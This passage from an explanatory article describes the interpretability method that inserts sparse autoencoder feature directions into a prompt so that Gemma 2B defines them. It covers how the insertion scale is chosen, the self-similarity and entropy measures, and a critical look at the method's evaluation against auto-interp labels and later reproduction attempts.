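# Self-explaining SAE features: asking a language model to describe its own latents

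## What are sparse autoencoder features, and why ask a model to explain its own?

Self-explanation is a method for labeling the features of a language model. It is used in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how. Features, which some papers call latents, are directions in the model's internal activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to pick out. An SAE can yield thousands or millions of features, none of which comes with a description. To get one, a researcher puts a feature into a prompt in place of a word and asks the model to define that word.

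Dmitrii Kharlapenko, neverix (an online handle), Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy proposed the method in *Self-explaining SAE features*, posted on 5 August 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research that shares posts with the discussion site LessWrong. The work came out of a research sprint in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme in AI safety research where Nanda and Conmy were mentors in the summer of 2024. The post is short and came with a tool and example code, and the four researchers expected others to find many improvements.

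### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers. For Gemma 2B, the small Google model at the centre of the post, the list has 2,048 entries. Every layer then reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. If $h^{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, the layer does two things:

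$$\hat h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = \hat h^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell})$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position by itself. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which passes through the whole network at every position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now common view of the stream as a communication channel between the parts of the model. After the last layer, one more projection turns the residual stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

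### Breaking an activation into features

Reading those 2,048 numbers one at a time reveals little, and single neurons are not much better, since most are active in several unrelated contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, works from two hypotheses about how a network stores concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If both hold, one can hope to find a large dictionary of directions and rebuild any activation from a few of them.

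An SAE learns such a dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i^{enc} \cdot x + b_i^{enc})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either silent or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat x = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

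The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and it is what self-explanation inserts into the prompt. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them.

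This toy example uses a residual stream with three dimensions and a dictionary of five features. To keep the arithmetic simple, each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction and the biases are zero. The activation is $x = (2, 3, 4.2)$.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Dot product with x | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5.16 | 5.16 |
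| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −0.92 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −3.6 | 0 |

Only features 1 and 2 are active. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5.16 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3.096, 4.128), which is 0.12 away from the original.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* (2024), by the LessWrong writer mwatkins, describes four SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on Gemma 2B's residual stream. Each has 16,384 features for the stream's 2,048 dimensions, or eight per dimension. The largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features. In all of those three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, may include a good deal of activity that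 no feature covers.

The loss rewards accurate sums with few terms, and nothing in the procedure refers to words or meanings. Training produces a numbered list of directions, and someone has to find out afterwards that feature 4088 has to do with "mission". Other features are harder to name. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, a later paper by Kharlapenko, Stepan Shabalin, Fazl Barez, Conmy and Nanda (2025), studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It describes an antonym feature that is active on the word "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite. Knowing that the feature is active on "and" would tell a reader very little about it.

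### How features usually get their labels

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists two ways to interpret a feature: find the inputs that activate it most, or intervene on the model with the decoder direction and watch what changes. Auto-interp, short for automated interpretability, hands the first job to a language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version that works roughly like this:

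1. Run the model and its SAE over a large text collection and record where each feature is active. Their collection had 10 million tokens.
2. Pick out passages for each feature. The usual choice is the maximum activating examples, the passages on which the feature is most active. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and tested several ways of choosing them.
3. Show the passages to a language model, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of the common pattern. Here the model was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose weights are public.

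In one example, the passages include "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The resulting label describes words for directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

Kharlapenko and colleagues called auto-interp useful and somewhat effective, but objected that it requires activations over millions of tokens and paid access to a large closed model, which is a burden for researchers outside the big laboratories. The second objection soon weakened. Paulo and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in October 2024, put the cost of labelling a million features with Llama at $200. Checking the labels costs more, at an estimated $588 per 100,000 features for detection scoring, which tests whether a judge model can use a label to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. Self-explanations need checking too, so switching methods does not remove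 that cost.

The need for text is harder to avoid, because a feature has to be active somewhere in the collection before anyone can label it this way. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the larger model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. This was partly because the researchers had split the text into 256-token passages. With 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% were never active.

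Auto-interp can also miss what activates a feature more weakly when the labelling model receives only the passages where the feature fires most strongly. For example, Templeton and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. A label written from the top examples would name the bridge and miss the rest. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were concise and specific, but less accurate on passages with weaker activations. Sampling passages from the whole activation range reduced this loss, but risked producing labels too broad to be informative. People disagree about how much meaning the weaker activations carry. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak ones to carry little, and they note that the largest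 have the most impact on the model's behaviour.

Sampling does not help with features whose pattern is in the output. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. A method that starts from the decoder direction might do better here, because that direction is what the feature adds to the residual stream that later layers read.

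Many labels of this kind are on Neuronpedia, which its *Introduction* describes as an open-source platform for interpretability research and a public database of features, activations and explanations. Johnny Lin first built it as a game in which players explained neurons. By Neuronpedia's own count, players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, before the site shifted its focus to researchers in early 2024. Each feature's page shows the texts that activate the feature most and the tokens it promotes. Kharlapenko and colleagues took their Gemma features from Neuronpedia, along with the labels they compared with their own.

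### Letting a model describe a vector

Two papers from early 2024 had already tried, without a labelled dataset, to get a model to explain a single activation from a single prompt.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a language model's ability to repeat or summarise a message, but put a vector where the message would go. They first ran an ordinary prompt through the model and saved the residual stream vector at one layer and one position. Then they ran a second prompt, such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", in which [X] is a placeholder. At an early layer, they replaced the placeholder's vector with the saved one and let the model generate text as usual, repeating the replacement for every new token. Their main setup used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with five placeholders in the prompt and the replacement at layer 3.

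Chen and colleagues hypothesise that a vector from deep inside a model can make sense at layer 3 because every layer adds to the same stream, so different layers come to share a representation. They tested the method on TextWorld, a generator of small text-game worlds, by checking whether the explanations gave the correct state of an object mentioned in the prompt. The explanations recovered 60% to 80% of this information, about as much as a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activations) trained on 100 examples.

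*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned the same idea into a general framework. The researcher chooses a target prompt, a position in it, a layer, the model that will process it and, if needed, a transformation of the vector. One experiment generated descriptions of the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers. The descriptions were first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. *Patchscopes* also gives a caution that applies to all methods of this kind. The layers after the insertion can add information of their own, so a correct description does not prove that all of its information was in the vector.

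Both methods are variants of activation patching. Normally, a researcher copies an activation from one run into the corresponding place in another and checks whether the next-token prediction changes. A change suggests that relevant information passes through that place. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that their use of patching differs in producing a text of many tokens and in allowing the inserted vector to be of a different kind from the one it replaces, as long as both have the same number of entries.

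Experimenters can insert a decoder direction only because of that second freedom, since the direction was never an activation in any run of the model. In the toy example, the activation was close to a sum of two directions, and a real activation may combine hundreds. A decoder direction also has no natural length, so the experimenter must choose a scale, the number that multiplies the direction before insertion, and the explanations depend heavily on that choice.

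The post also credits an earlier explanation method. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023) prompted the older model GPT-J with "A typical definition of" followed by a made-up token, whose vector could be any point in the model's embedding space.

### Why try it on features

Kharlapenko and colleagues had practical reasons for applying the idea to SAEs. It requires no maximum activating examples, so a feature that never appears in a text sample is as easy to query as any other. It also requires no model besides the one under study, so they ran only Gemma 2B and did not need a model like GPT-4.

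They also suggested that one could consider the explanation more truthful to the source, because the feature's own vector produces it. This is only partly true. An SAE's encoder weights determine when a feature is active, but self-explanation uses only the feature's decoder direction, so it gives at best indirect evidence about which texts activate the feature. A fluent explanation can also add details that the vector doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues give the example of an explanation that calls Mount Everest a popular tourist attraction, when the vector may have contained the mountain but nothing about tourism.

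Later work gives some support to having the same model do the explaining. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model explains its own features better than other models do, even more capable ones. That result is for models given extra training on the task, which significantly outperformed the 2024 post's method, which uses no training.

"Self-explaining SAE features" states at the top, "We aren't confident you should use our method over auto-interp." It suggests that researchers might gain from reading both explanations of a feature, since the two methods make different errors.

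## How does a model explain a feature, and why does the scale matter?

### From a direction to a definition

Kharlapenko and colleagues ask about a feature as if it were an unfamiliar word. The user's question is `What is the meaning of the word "X"?`, and they start the model's reply with `The meaning of the word "X" is "`. The model continues from there, so its next tokens fall inside the quotation marks, where a definition belongs. Without the half-written reply, the model could output a question about what X stands for or a discussion of algebra.

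As it stands, the prompt asks about a letter of the alphabet. To turn it into a question about a feature, the experimenter changes what most of the network receives at that letter. The prompt runs through the first layers as usual. At layer 2, the experimenter discards the residual stream vector at each X and puts the feature's decoder direction there, multiplied by the scale $s$:

$$h^{2}_{X} \leftarrow s \cdot d_i$$

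As in *SelfIE*, the rest of the prompt keeps its own vectors, and the model then generates text as usual. The procedure takes a few minutes to implement with a common interpretability library.

The features in the post come from SAEs at layers 6 and 12 of Gemma 2B, so the method inserts the direction several layers before the one where the SAE found it. This relies on the hypothesis from *SelfIE* that a model's layers share a representation. The insertion point seems to make little difference. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that layer 0 or the input embedding works as well, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that the first few layers work about equally well.

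When the feature is inserted at a later layer, the layers before it still process the original placeholder, so other positions in the prompt can pick up information about the letter X. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by inserting at the embedding, before any layer has processed the placeholder. The leak may explain why Minh Nguyen, a reader of the 2024 post who tried the method, found that explanations drifted towards letters and characters at higher scales. Nguyen cut the prompt down to little more than the placeholder and a question mark, and replaced X with the special token that Gemma's tokenizer reserves for unreadable text. The explanations became more consistent, though Nguyen judged this by eye on a handful of features.

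### Too little and too much

Choosing the scale $s$ is the hard part. When it is too low, the model gives a wide range of contradictory explanations, and when it is too high, the explanations become generic. In one example from the post, the model defines the word as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words" that refers to some specific thing, which is true of nearly any word and doesn't help identify the feature. A useful explanation, if there is one, comes from a scale between these extremes, and the right scale differs from feature to feature.

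Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that at low scales the signal may simply be too weak for the model to detect. The way a transformer adds up its results makes this plausible. Gemma's layers rescale each vector to a standard length before working on it, so the first layer after the insertion computes the same thing at scale 10 as at scale 100. The difference lies in the running total to which the layer adds its output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoder direction has length 1 and that the layer adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the new total and the decoder direction, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, is then:

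| Scale | Cosine similarity after one layer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 / √(5² + 20²) ≈ 0.24 |
| 40 | 40 / √(40² + 20²) ≈ 0.89 |
| 200 | 200 / √(200² + 20²) ≈ 0.995 |

At scale 5, the layer's output swamps the feature after a single step. At scale 200, the direction passes through almost unchanged, and the layers can do very little of the processing they would do on an ordinary word. That may be why the definitions become generic, but the post does not explain this half of the problem.

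The text gives no sign of when the scale is wrong. Pepper and colleagues stress that explanations remain fluent outside the good range, and they show this with a feature from a Llama model that is active on code defining event handlers, the functions a program runs when something happens. They used nearly the same prompt, without any training, at three scales:

| Scale | Explanation (shortened) | Texts that activated the feature |
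|---|---|---|
| 1 | a small hill or mound of earth, sometimes a burial site | 0% |
| 2 | a device or system that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| 3 | a formal meeting or announcement | 3% |

The last column comes from generation scoring, where a model writes new texts to fit the explanation and the experimenters check whether they activate the feature. The explanation at scale 2 is at least related to the truth. But all three read like dictionary entries, and someone who saw only the one about the hill would have no reason to doubt it. Pepper and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. These scales can't be compared with those for Gemma because the model and the insertion point are different.

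*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* deals with the problem in its tests by trying five scales, from 1 to 50 times the feature's direction, and counting only the best explanation for each feature. The paper treats the resulting score as an upper bound. A researcher with an unlabelled feature can't pick the best explanation this way, because there is no reference label to grade against.

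Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 explanations per feature in their evaluation, at scales from 0 to 200. For an SAE with 16,384 features, someone would have to read more than half a million explanations, most of them wrong or empty. They therefore looked for a number that could be computed while the model generates its answer and would indicate the right scale.

### Self-similarity

If the model has picked up the feature, information about it should be present wherever the model prepares its answer. The natural place to look is a late layer at the last token of the prompt, because the first word of the explanation comes from there. Self-similarity is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at that position, taken at layer 16 of Gemma 2B's 18 layers, and the feature's decoder direction:

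$$\text{self-similarity}(s) = \cos\left(h^{16}_{\text{last}}(s),\; d_i\right)$$

The experimenter inserts the direction at X and measures it at a different position. A high value there means that attention carried the direction from X.

Self-similarity keeps rising past the best scale, well into the range where the explanations are generic. A high value therefore doesn't mean that the model made sense of the feature, and choosing the scale with the highest value would select explanations that are too vague. Self-similarity can also serve as a warning, because the method often cannot explain a feature whose self-similarity stays low at every scale.

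The shape of the curve may be more informative than its peak. One reader pointed out that in the post's graphs a smooth curve bends the other way in the middle, and that this section seemed to match the scales that gave correct explanations. Kharlapenko and colleagues replied that the pattern was common, but they were not confident enough to propose a particular form for it.

### Entropy

The second measure uses the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

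$$H(s) = -\sum_t p_s(t) \log_2 p_s(t)$$

Here $p_s(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ when the feature is inserted at scale $s$. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token, and 3 bits if it divides the probability equally among eight tokens. *Patchscopes* uses a similar measure, called surprisal, for another purpose.

Entropy tends to grow with scale, which helps detect the point where the model loses the feature and starts producing generic text. Before that point, entropy often has a local minimum at scales of about 30 to 50, which frequently coincides with the best explanation. Searching for the lowest entropy overall would usually miss this minimum, because the global minimum tends to be at a lower scale, sometimes 0.

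At scale 0 the inserted vector is all zeros and contains no information about the feature, but the model can still assign a very high probability to one first token. Many definitions start with "a", whether or not they are right, so a high first-token probability is weak evidence that the rest of the explanation will be good.

Kharlapenko and colleagues did have a theoretical argument for entropy, based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For the feature $f$ and the first answer token $t$ it is:

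$$I(t; f) = H(t) - H(t \mid f)$$

$H(t)$ is the uncertainty about the first token when the feature is unknown, and $H(t \mid f)$ is the average uncertainty once the feature is known. A model that defines its features will start differently for different ones, so the mutual information is above zero. It is close to zero if the model ignores the feature. A low $H(t \mid f)$ would then be a sign that the model is using the feature.

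This argument does not fully justify the measure they used. The formula concerns an average over many features, so to apply it to one feature at a time they had to assume that different features have similar entropies. $H(t)$ also changes with the scale. At scale 0 every feature produces the same probabilities, so the mutual information is zero however low the entropy is. The post calls the argument highly speculative and tells readers that "you can safely ignore it". Its authors still thought the theory was correct, but preliminary experiments supported it only weakly. The case for entropy therefore rests on the observed dip in the curve.

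### Combining the two

Self-similarity errs towards high scales and entropy towards low ones, so Kharlapenko and colleagues combined them. They normalised both, because their raw values differ a great deal in size, and took a weighted difference:

$$\text{composite}(s) = \alpha \cdot \text{self-similarity}(s) - (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{entropy}(s)$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The following example uses invented, already normalised numbers and $\alpha = 0.5$:

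| Scale | Self-similarity | Entropy | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 120 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Selecting by self-similarity alone would give scale 120, while entropy is lowest at scale 0. The composite score is best at 40, where self-similarity is already high and entropy has dipped. With these numbers, 40 remains the best scale for any weight between about 0.11 and 0.75. Above that, self-similarity outweighs entropy and the best scale becomes 120.

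Kharlapenko and colleagues did little to tune $\alpha$ and called the composite a decent baseline. They kept the three highest-scoring explanations of each feature, so a researcher has three to read instead of 32. They report that the best scale was among those three much more often than with either measure alone, but the post gives no percentages.

Real curves are also less tidy than the ones in the table. Replying to the reader who had asked about the curves' shape, the researchers listed random spikes, self-similarity that rises slowly at large scales, and entropy that peaks at the start. They thought that a person looking at the graph could often do better than the formula, and that a peak-finding algorithm perhaps could too.

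### What else they tried

Classifier-free guidance is a technique for making a model follow its input more closely. The experimenter computes the next-token prediction twice, once with the input of interest and once with a neutral one, and then exaggerates the difference between the two. Here the neutral input replaced the feature with a normalised average of the model's word embeddings. In principle, this should remove text the model would have written about any word, which is the kind of text it wrongly produces at high scales. Guidance brought no significant improvement, and at strengths above 2 the results got worse.

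They also tried a cross-entropy measure, which compares the probabilities for the first answer token with those that an average token embedding produces. In most cases it behaved much like entropy and was not particularly useful, even though it measures how far the feature changes the answer. Entropy's main weakness is that it measures only how certain the answer is.

*SelfIE* used five placeholders in a row, and a reader asked in a comment thread whether repeating X would help here too. Kharlapenko and colleagues replied that it had not worked well with a second type of prompt, which asks the model to repeat the word instead of defining it. As far as they remembered, it had not done much for the meaning prompt either, but they gave no figures.

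A reader also proposed measuring the average length of the other token vectors in the prompt and choosing the scale that gives the inserted vector the same length. The suggestion went unanswered. It would take little compute, and it fits the post's remark that the best scale can vary with the size of the residual stream. But it is unlikely to be a full solution, because it gives the same scale to any two features whose decoder directions have equal length, and the good range varies between features.

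Researchers have since applied the idea to explainers that they train. In *SAEVerbalizer*, for example, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) scale each direction to the average length of the vectors where they add it. The strength of the insertion can still matter. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that a stronger insertion raised the score on a hallucination test from 79% to 85%.

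## How accurate were the explanations, and where did they fail?

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the method on half of Gemma 2B's layer 6 features (about 8,200). They generated 32 explanations for each feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and removed the features whose self-similarity stayed low throughout. Llama 70B then judged whether the explanations agreed with the feature's auto-interp label from Neuronpedia. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 explanations and about 54% with only the three that had the highest composite scores.

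The figures that the post calls accuracy measure agreement between self-explanations and auto-interp labels. Both can be wrong in the same way, and where they differ, the self-explanation may be the better one. Later work gives good reasons not to treat auto-interp labels as ground truth. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia's label linked to web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that labels describing the content of a text were largely accurate on the passages used to generate them, but unreliable on other sentences, even in the same language. Complete failures may be rare. In one Llama SAE, Pepper and colleagues found 30 features out of 4,541 for which no paraphrase of the auto-interp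 label produced an activating text, although other descriptions of some of those features produced one every time.

The rise from 51% to 54% is strange because the top three explanations are a subset of the 32. If one match is enough, a consistent judge should find at least as many agreements with the full list. Perhaps Llama judged less accurately when given the long lists, in which most explanations are wrong or empty. The post also doesn't report how often Llama found agreement between a feature's explanations and the label of an unrelated feature. This control would help because a vague definition can seem to fit almost anything.

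Removing features with low self-similarity also affects the result, because the method is most likely to get these wrong. The post does not say how many were removed. Some may have been dead features, which are never active and so have nothing to explain. In the release notes, *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, Joseph Bloom estimates that up to 7,000 of this SAE's 16,384 features are dead. Bloom describes the release as "quick and dirty" and had raised the learning rate tenfold to see whether training would go faster.

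### Grading the disagreements by hand

The researchers then took a random sample of 100 features on which Llama had found a disagreement using all 32 explanations, and graded both labels themselves. They did this twice, once more leniently towards self-explanation, because whether some self-explanations count as correct depends on how strict the grader is. For example, the strongest activations of feature 11866 are all on the word "compile", with weaker ones on some synonyms. Auto-interp correctly labelled it as a "compile" feature, while the self-explanations gave the broader meaning of the word without the word itself.

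| Verdict | Forgiving | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only self-explanation right | 33 | 20 |
| Only auto-interp right | 9 | 21 |
| Both right | 30 | 29 |
| Both right, but the right self-explanation was outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Kharlapenko and colleagues concluded that self-explanation may be "at least as accurate as auto-interp, if not more so". They did not analyse the counts further in the post. The calculations below are not theirs, but use only the numbers they published there.

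The sample contains only features on which the two methods disagreed, so it can't be used to calculate either method's overall accuracy. Under the forgiving standard, self-explanation was right for 68 of the 100 features. Its accuracy over all the tested features would be about 84% if both methods were right wherever they agreed, and about 33% if both were wrong there.

The difference between the methods is easier to estimate, because features on which they agree count the same for both. Self-explanation's lead of 24 (33 to 9) among the 100 disagreements corresponds to about 12 percentage points over all the tested features. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 3,000 samples. But under the strict standard the lead of 24 becomes a deficit of 1, so the result depends on how much credit one gives a definition that never names the word.

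The second evaluation also changed more than the strictness towards self-explanation. According to the post, the two evaluations differed in how flexibly the researchers interpreted the self-explanations, which should not affect auto-interp's total. But auto-interp was right for 44 features under the forgiving standard (9 + 30 + 5) and 60 under the strict one (21 + 29 + 10), so at least 16 features moved from a row that gives auto-interp no credit to one that does. The number of features that both methods got right also rose, from 35 to 39, though a stricter standard should have lowered it. The graders may have become more generous towards auto-interp in the second round, or changed their minds about what some features represent.

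### Thirty-two attempts against one

In the hand evaluation, self-explanation could count as right if any of its 32 explanations for a feature was right, whereas auto-interp had only one label per feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* treats its best-of-five score for the untrained method as an upper bound because of the same problem.

The table allows a partial correction. If only the top three explanations count, self-explanation is right for at most 63 features under the forgiving standard (33 + 30), against 44 for auto-interp. Under the strict standard it is right for at most 49 (20 + 29), against 60, so auto-interp was ahead by at least 11 for someone who wants to know the actual word. The self-explanation totals are maximums because the table doesn't separately list features where only self-explanation was right and the right answer was outside the top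 three. The correction is partial because self-explanation still gets three attempts to auto-interp's one.

### A weak set of labels to beat

Neuronpedia's labels were not a strong example of auto-interp. GPT-3.5, a comparatively weak model by 2024, wrote them using a method OpenAI developed for explaining single neurons, which Neuronpedia lists as `oai_token-act-pair`. While grading, Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed that many labels seemed to depend on only a few of the maximum activating examples, and the makers of the labels later confirmed this.

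Some of the results are poor. Neuronpedia's GPT-3.5 label for feature 14550, in the same layer, describes proper nouns for a specific place or person, "likely related to a news article". That description could apply to thousands of features, and GPT-3.5 seems to have seen a handful of passages and guessed where they came from.

The researchers acknowledged in the post's opening summary that the comparison was not fully fair. They also saw it as an advantage that their method had done well without an expensive model. That is a reasonable point about cost, but beating these labels is little evidence of how accurate self-explanation would be compared with auto-interp done well.

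### Who decides what is correct?

A commenter asked how the researchers had determined what a feature meant when they marked one method right and the other wrong. The commenter doubted that people can always get this right by reading the texts that activate a feature, especially at weaker activations, where the meaning can shift. Kharlapenko and colleagues replied that they had looked at random examples from different activation levels and used their own judgement as a "potentially very inaccurate" proxy, and that readers could check the features on Neuronpedia. They had also built an automatic scorer around Llama 3 70B but had not used it because, as far as they recalled, it was too slow with so many explanations per feature.

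The reader remained sceptical, having seen many features whose meaning seemed obvious until someone tried to use the label to predict when the feature would be active. Often, such a feature clearly responds to a certain word, but only some of the time, and nobody can work out why. A grader who sees only texts that activate the feature would never notice this, because they don't see the texts where the word appears and the feature is inactive.

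The objection applies to both methods, so it does not by itself favour either. But bias could favour the graders' own method, which they were comparing with someone else's. The post does not mention hiding which label came from which method, and this would have been difficult because one method produces dictionary definitions. The outcome depends on how lenient the grading is, so even a slight bias could affect it.

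### Meaning without the word

The model often fails to produce the exact token that activates a feature, even when it describes the meaning well. Kharlapenko and colleagues considered this the method's most prominent limitation, and the "compile" feature is an example. The prompt makes this failure more likely because it asks what a word means, and a good answer does not simply repeat the word. A researcher might still guess "compile" from the definition. The researchers say that the method in general covers the full range of a feature's activations at once, but they treat the missing word here as a shortcoming.

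Feature 14054 is active only on words that start with "Char". These words share only their spelling, so the feature has no meaning to report. When asked for a definition, the model sometimes defined one of these words. One explanation was "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and another described something beautiful, pleasant or charming. A reader could not tell from these explanations that the feature responds to the letters "Char". The same problem affects any feature that responds to a single token or a grammatical pattern.

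For these cases the researchers tried a second prompt, an instruction to repeat "X" four times exactly as written. The model's reply is already started with a numbered list of the first three copies, so the model only has to fill in the fourth. As before, the feature's direction replaces the vector at each X. This worked to some extent on the "Char" feature. Self-similarity and entropy still help to choose the scale, and self-similarity tends to be a little higher than with the first prompt. But the curves for the two prompts often look alike, so a feature with low self-similarity under one prompt usually has low self-similarity under the other too.

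### Telling when an explanation has failed

A low maximum self-similarity is the main sign that an explanation may be wrong. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that it identified many errors, but they also gave an example of a correct explanation with a low value and an incorrect one with a high value.

"Self-explaining SAE features" interprets feature 2060 in layer 12 as a reference from "the first" to "the second", and the explanations from both prompts partly match this. But the feature has low self-similarity, so the automated test would discard these partly correct explanations.

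Feature 8912 in layer 6, which the post calls the "Sara"/"trace" feature, has high self-similarity, yet both prompts failed to interpret it correctly. Its GPT-3.5 label on Neuronpedia is "mentions of the name 'Sara'", and the tokens it promotes most are versions of that name, followed by a mix including "Traces" and the German cities Rostock and Erfurt. The same page lists its activation density as 0.622%, or about one token in 160, which is far more often than ordinary web text mentions anyone called Sara. The GPT-3.5 label is probably incomplete too, and the feature may have no simple description.

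Failures of the "repeat" prompt are easier to recognise than fluent but wrong definitions. The model usually outputs a blank or the word "repeat", which it has probably copied from the instruction. When the prompt fails completely, the model does this at most scales and outputs unrelated tokens at the others.

Self-similarity also varies by layer, so a researcher has to tune the threshold for each SAE and for the layer where the measurement takes place. As a rough guide, the post says that a value above about 0.01 generally indicates a successful explanation. That is a very low bar. The cosine similarity of two random vectors with 2,048 entries, the width of Gemma 2B's residual stream, averages zero and typically deviates from it by

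$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2048}} \approx 0.022$$

in either direction. About a third of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.01 by luck, and taking the highest value over many scales gives luck more opportunities. Real activations are not random vectors, so the rule may have worked on the features the researchers examined. But a value of 0.01 is no evidence in itself that the model has picked up the feature. A better check might be how far self-similarity rises above its value at scale 0.

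### Attempts to reproduce and improve the results

Minh Nguyen's informal experiments, posted in the comments in August 2024, cover several of the same features. With the shortened prompt and the neutral placeholder token, Nguyen got the exact token for the "Char" feature about 80% of the time. The original prompt had given definitions such as "a quantity of something; a weight". The new outputs contained "char" or "Charlie", but the definitions around them were no better. One described a single item, especially a piece of metal or fruit, so a reader would still have to know which part of the answer to believe.

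Nguyen's most successful experiment combined self-explanation with maximum activating examples, which auto-interp also uses. Nguyen copied five to ten examples from Neuronpedia into the prompt, replaced the activating word in each with the placeholder, and inserted the feature there. The model could then see how the word was used without seeing the word itself. For "compile", it produced the word and an explanation every time at scales from 10 to 100. It also produced "Char" every time, and some of the explanations correctly named words like "charismatic" and "charitable", though others were about the Catholic Church instead.

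Some of this success may come from the examples alone. One of them has web beacons being used to do something to information about a reader's emails, and a language model could guess "compile" from that sentence without the feature. Nguyen did not report a run with the examples but without the feature, so it is unclear how much the feature contributed. The approach also doesn't work for features that have no activating texts, and the ability to explain such features is one of the main attractions of self-explanation. It also failed for a layer 12 feature that responds to pairs of names, even though the short prompt had captured the idea of a relationship. Nguyen suspected that it failed because the prompt asks about a word and the feature doesn't represent one.

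Nguyen had more trouble with the post's complex features, its most interesting examples, which include features for repeated words, romantic pairs and analogies. Many of these examples did not seem correct when Nguyen tried them. The "opposites" feature, number 12017, produced references to the People's Republic of China, and did so in the researchers' released notebook too. The complex features all come from layer 12, but the automated and manual evaluations covered only layer 6, so the evidence that the method can explain abstract features consists of selected examples.

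Nguyen guessed, "Maybe the model is wrong", and a mix-up is plausible. Bloom trained one layer 12 SAE on the base version of Gemma 2B and another on the instruction-tuned version (released as *Gemma 2b - IT - Residual Stream SAEs*). Both have 16,384 features, so number 12017 exists in each, but it can refer to unrelated directions because the SAEs were trained separately. Nguyen found it hard to match the right models, layers and features, and noted that some of the examples seemed to belong to the tuned version. No one in the comments confirmed this explanation, and Nguyen went on with the simple features that did reproduce.

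## How does the method fare against better labels and trained explainers?

Later tests scored explanations automatically and covered thousands of features instead of 100. Untrained self-explanation scored lower than existing auto-interp labels in these tests, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the measure.

### Untrained self-explanation against ordinary labels

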